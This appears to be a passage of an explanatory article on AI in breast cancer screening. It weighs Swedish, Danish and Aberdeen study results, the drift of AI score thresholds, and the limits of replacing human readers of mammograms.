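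The headline about a 12% cut in interval cancers is too strong, because chance could easily produce the difference between about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives a margin of error from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

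The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, whether or not they would soon have caused symptoms. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few perhaps never. Finding them earlier may help many women, but two years of follow-up can't show how many.

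The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers. Giving 90% of women one reading instead of two would by itself be expected to miss some cancers, so the marks probably contributed a lot. If so, the Swedish radiologists accepted many correct marks.

AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. That is a fair conclusion, since the AI group did at least as well with just over half the readings.

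Denmark has had similar results to Sweden's, though not in a trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the capital region introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, recalls fell by about a fifth and reading work fell by a third. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

### Seventeen arrangements in Scotland

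The Aberdeen study, GEMINI, compared ways of dividing the work of reading mammograms from the same 10,889 women. In the one arrangement that De Vries and colleagues tested live, women flagged only by the AI received an extra review, which found 11 more cancers. They ran the AI silently on every mammogram and used its results to simulate the other arrangements, 17 in all.

In one simulated arrangement, the AI replaced the second reader unless it or the first reader flagged the mammogram for possible recall. The researchers preferred an arrangement that combined this with the extra review.

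| | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of the AI's flags | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% | Measured |
| AI replaces the second reader when it agrees on no recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% | Simulated |
| Both together | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% | Partly simulated |

More cancers were detected, but this took extra work. The reduction in work was only simulated, and the simulation assumes that the first reader would be just as careful knowing that no colleague would check most of the negative results.

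The 31% saving is also based on one person doing the extra review. In Aberdeen two or three people did it, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The AI was also unable to read roughly a tenth of the examinations sent to it, so the saving across a whole programme would be lower than these percentages.

In the simulation, replacing the second reader missed none of the 106 cancers that ordinary screening had found. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a rule that missed 2% of cancers would still miss none of 106 about one time in eight.

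A stricter threshold for the extra review would have cut the number of flags from 1,345 to 896, and the readers would still have found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. The other 449 flags led to only one additional cancer, so a programme with few senior readers might reasonably choose not to review them.

### Errors that no clinician sees

All of these arrangements depend on thresholds, and an AI's scores can shift. In Aberdeen the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier data from there. The vendor had recommended recalibrating it before the study, but the researchers had neither the time nor the approvals. The shift created some extra reading. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous if the AI's normal readings were final, because more women with cancer would go home without anyone looking at their mammograms.

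Decision referral uses two thresholds, which gives some protection against shifts in the AI's scores at new sites. Leibig and colleagues had also set a single threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. At the new sites, the AI's sensitivity with that threshold was 2.6 percentage points below the radiologists', while decision referral kept its advantage. A small change in a woman's score can turn a positive result into a negative one when there is a single threshold, but with two it is more likely to move her case between the AI and a radiologist, who may still give the right answer. A large change could still move her score past both thresholds.

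Clinicians would also see a different mix of cases. If radiologists stopped reading the 63% of German mammograms that the AI classed as normal, about 16 in every 1,000 women whose mammograms they still read would have cancer, compared with 6 in every 1,000 of all women screened. Radiologists would recall women more readily, and could become less sure of what an ordinary mammogram looks like if they seldom saw one. The time saved would also be less than 63%, because clearly normal mammograms are usually the quickest to read.

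The most serious objection is that nobody would be able to notice when the AI is confident and wrong. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cases the AI classes as normal, but in screening the sample would have to be very large. If the AI leaves 3% of cancers among these cases, as in decision referral, about 1 in 3,500 of them would show a cancer. Radiologists would have to read about 35,000 to encounter ten cancers, and they would miss some of those.

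A random sample would still reveal a sudden failure, such as an AI that misreads images from a new machine. To detect a gradual decline, a programme would have to track interval cancers for years. The sample would also provide new readings for a rule like CoDoC's, which compares clinicians with the AI on the same cases. Without those readings, the comparison could not be updated once clinicians stopped reading the AI's share.

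### Where a person still decides

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In Aberdeen two people did, and the researchers designed the study around the wishes of screened women and readers, with AI supporting rather than replacing human decisions. The Stockholm hospital replaced only one of its two first readers with AI in 2023. These programmes have let AI do the second reading or choose who gets one, but humans still make the final decision to recall.

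Some UK skin clinics let DERM decide certain cases without a dermatologist. A skin clinic mainly needs to know whether one lesion is suspicious, which is a narrower question than a radiologist faces when reading a chest X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the tools the FDA has approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than act alone. A US hospital could use an AI to set the order in which radiologists read X-rays, but it would need a product approved to issue results that no radiologist has read before it could adopt the delegation rule favoured by Agarwal and colleagues' calculation.
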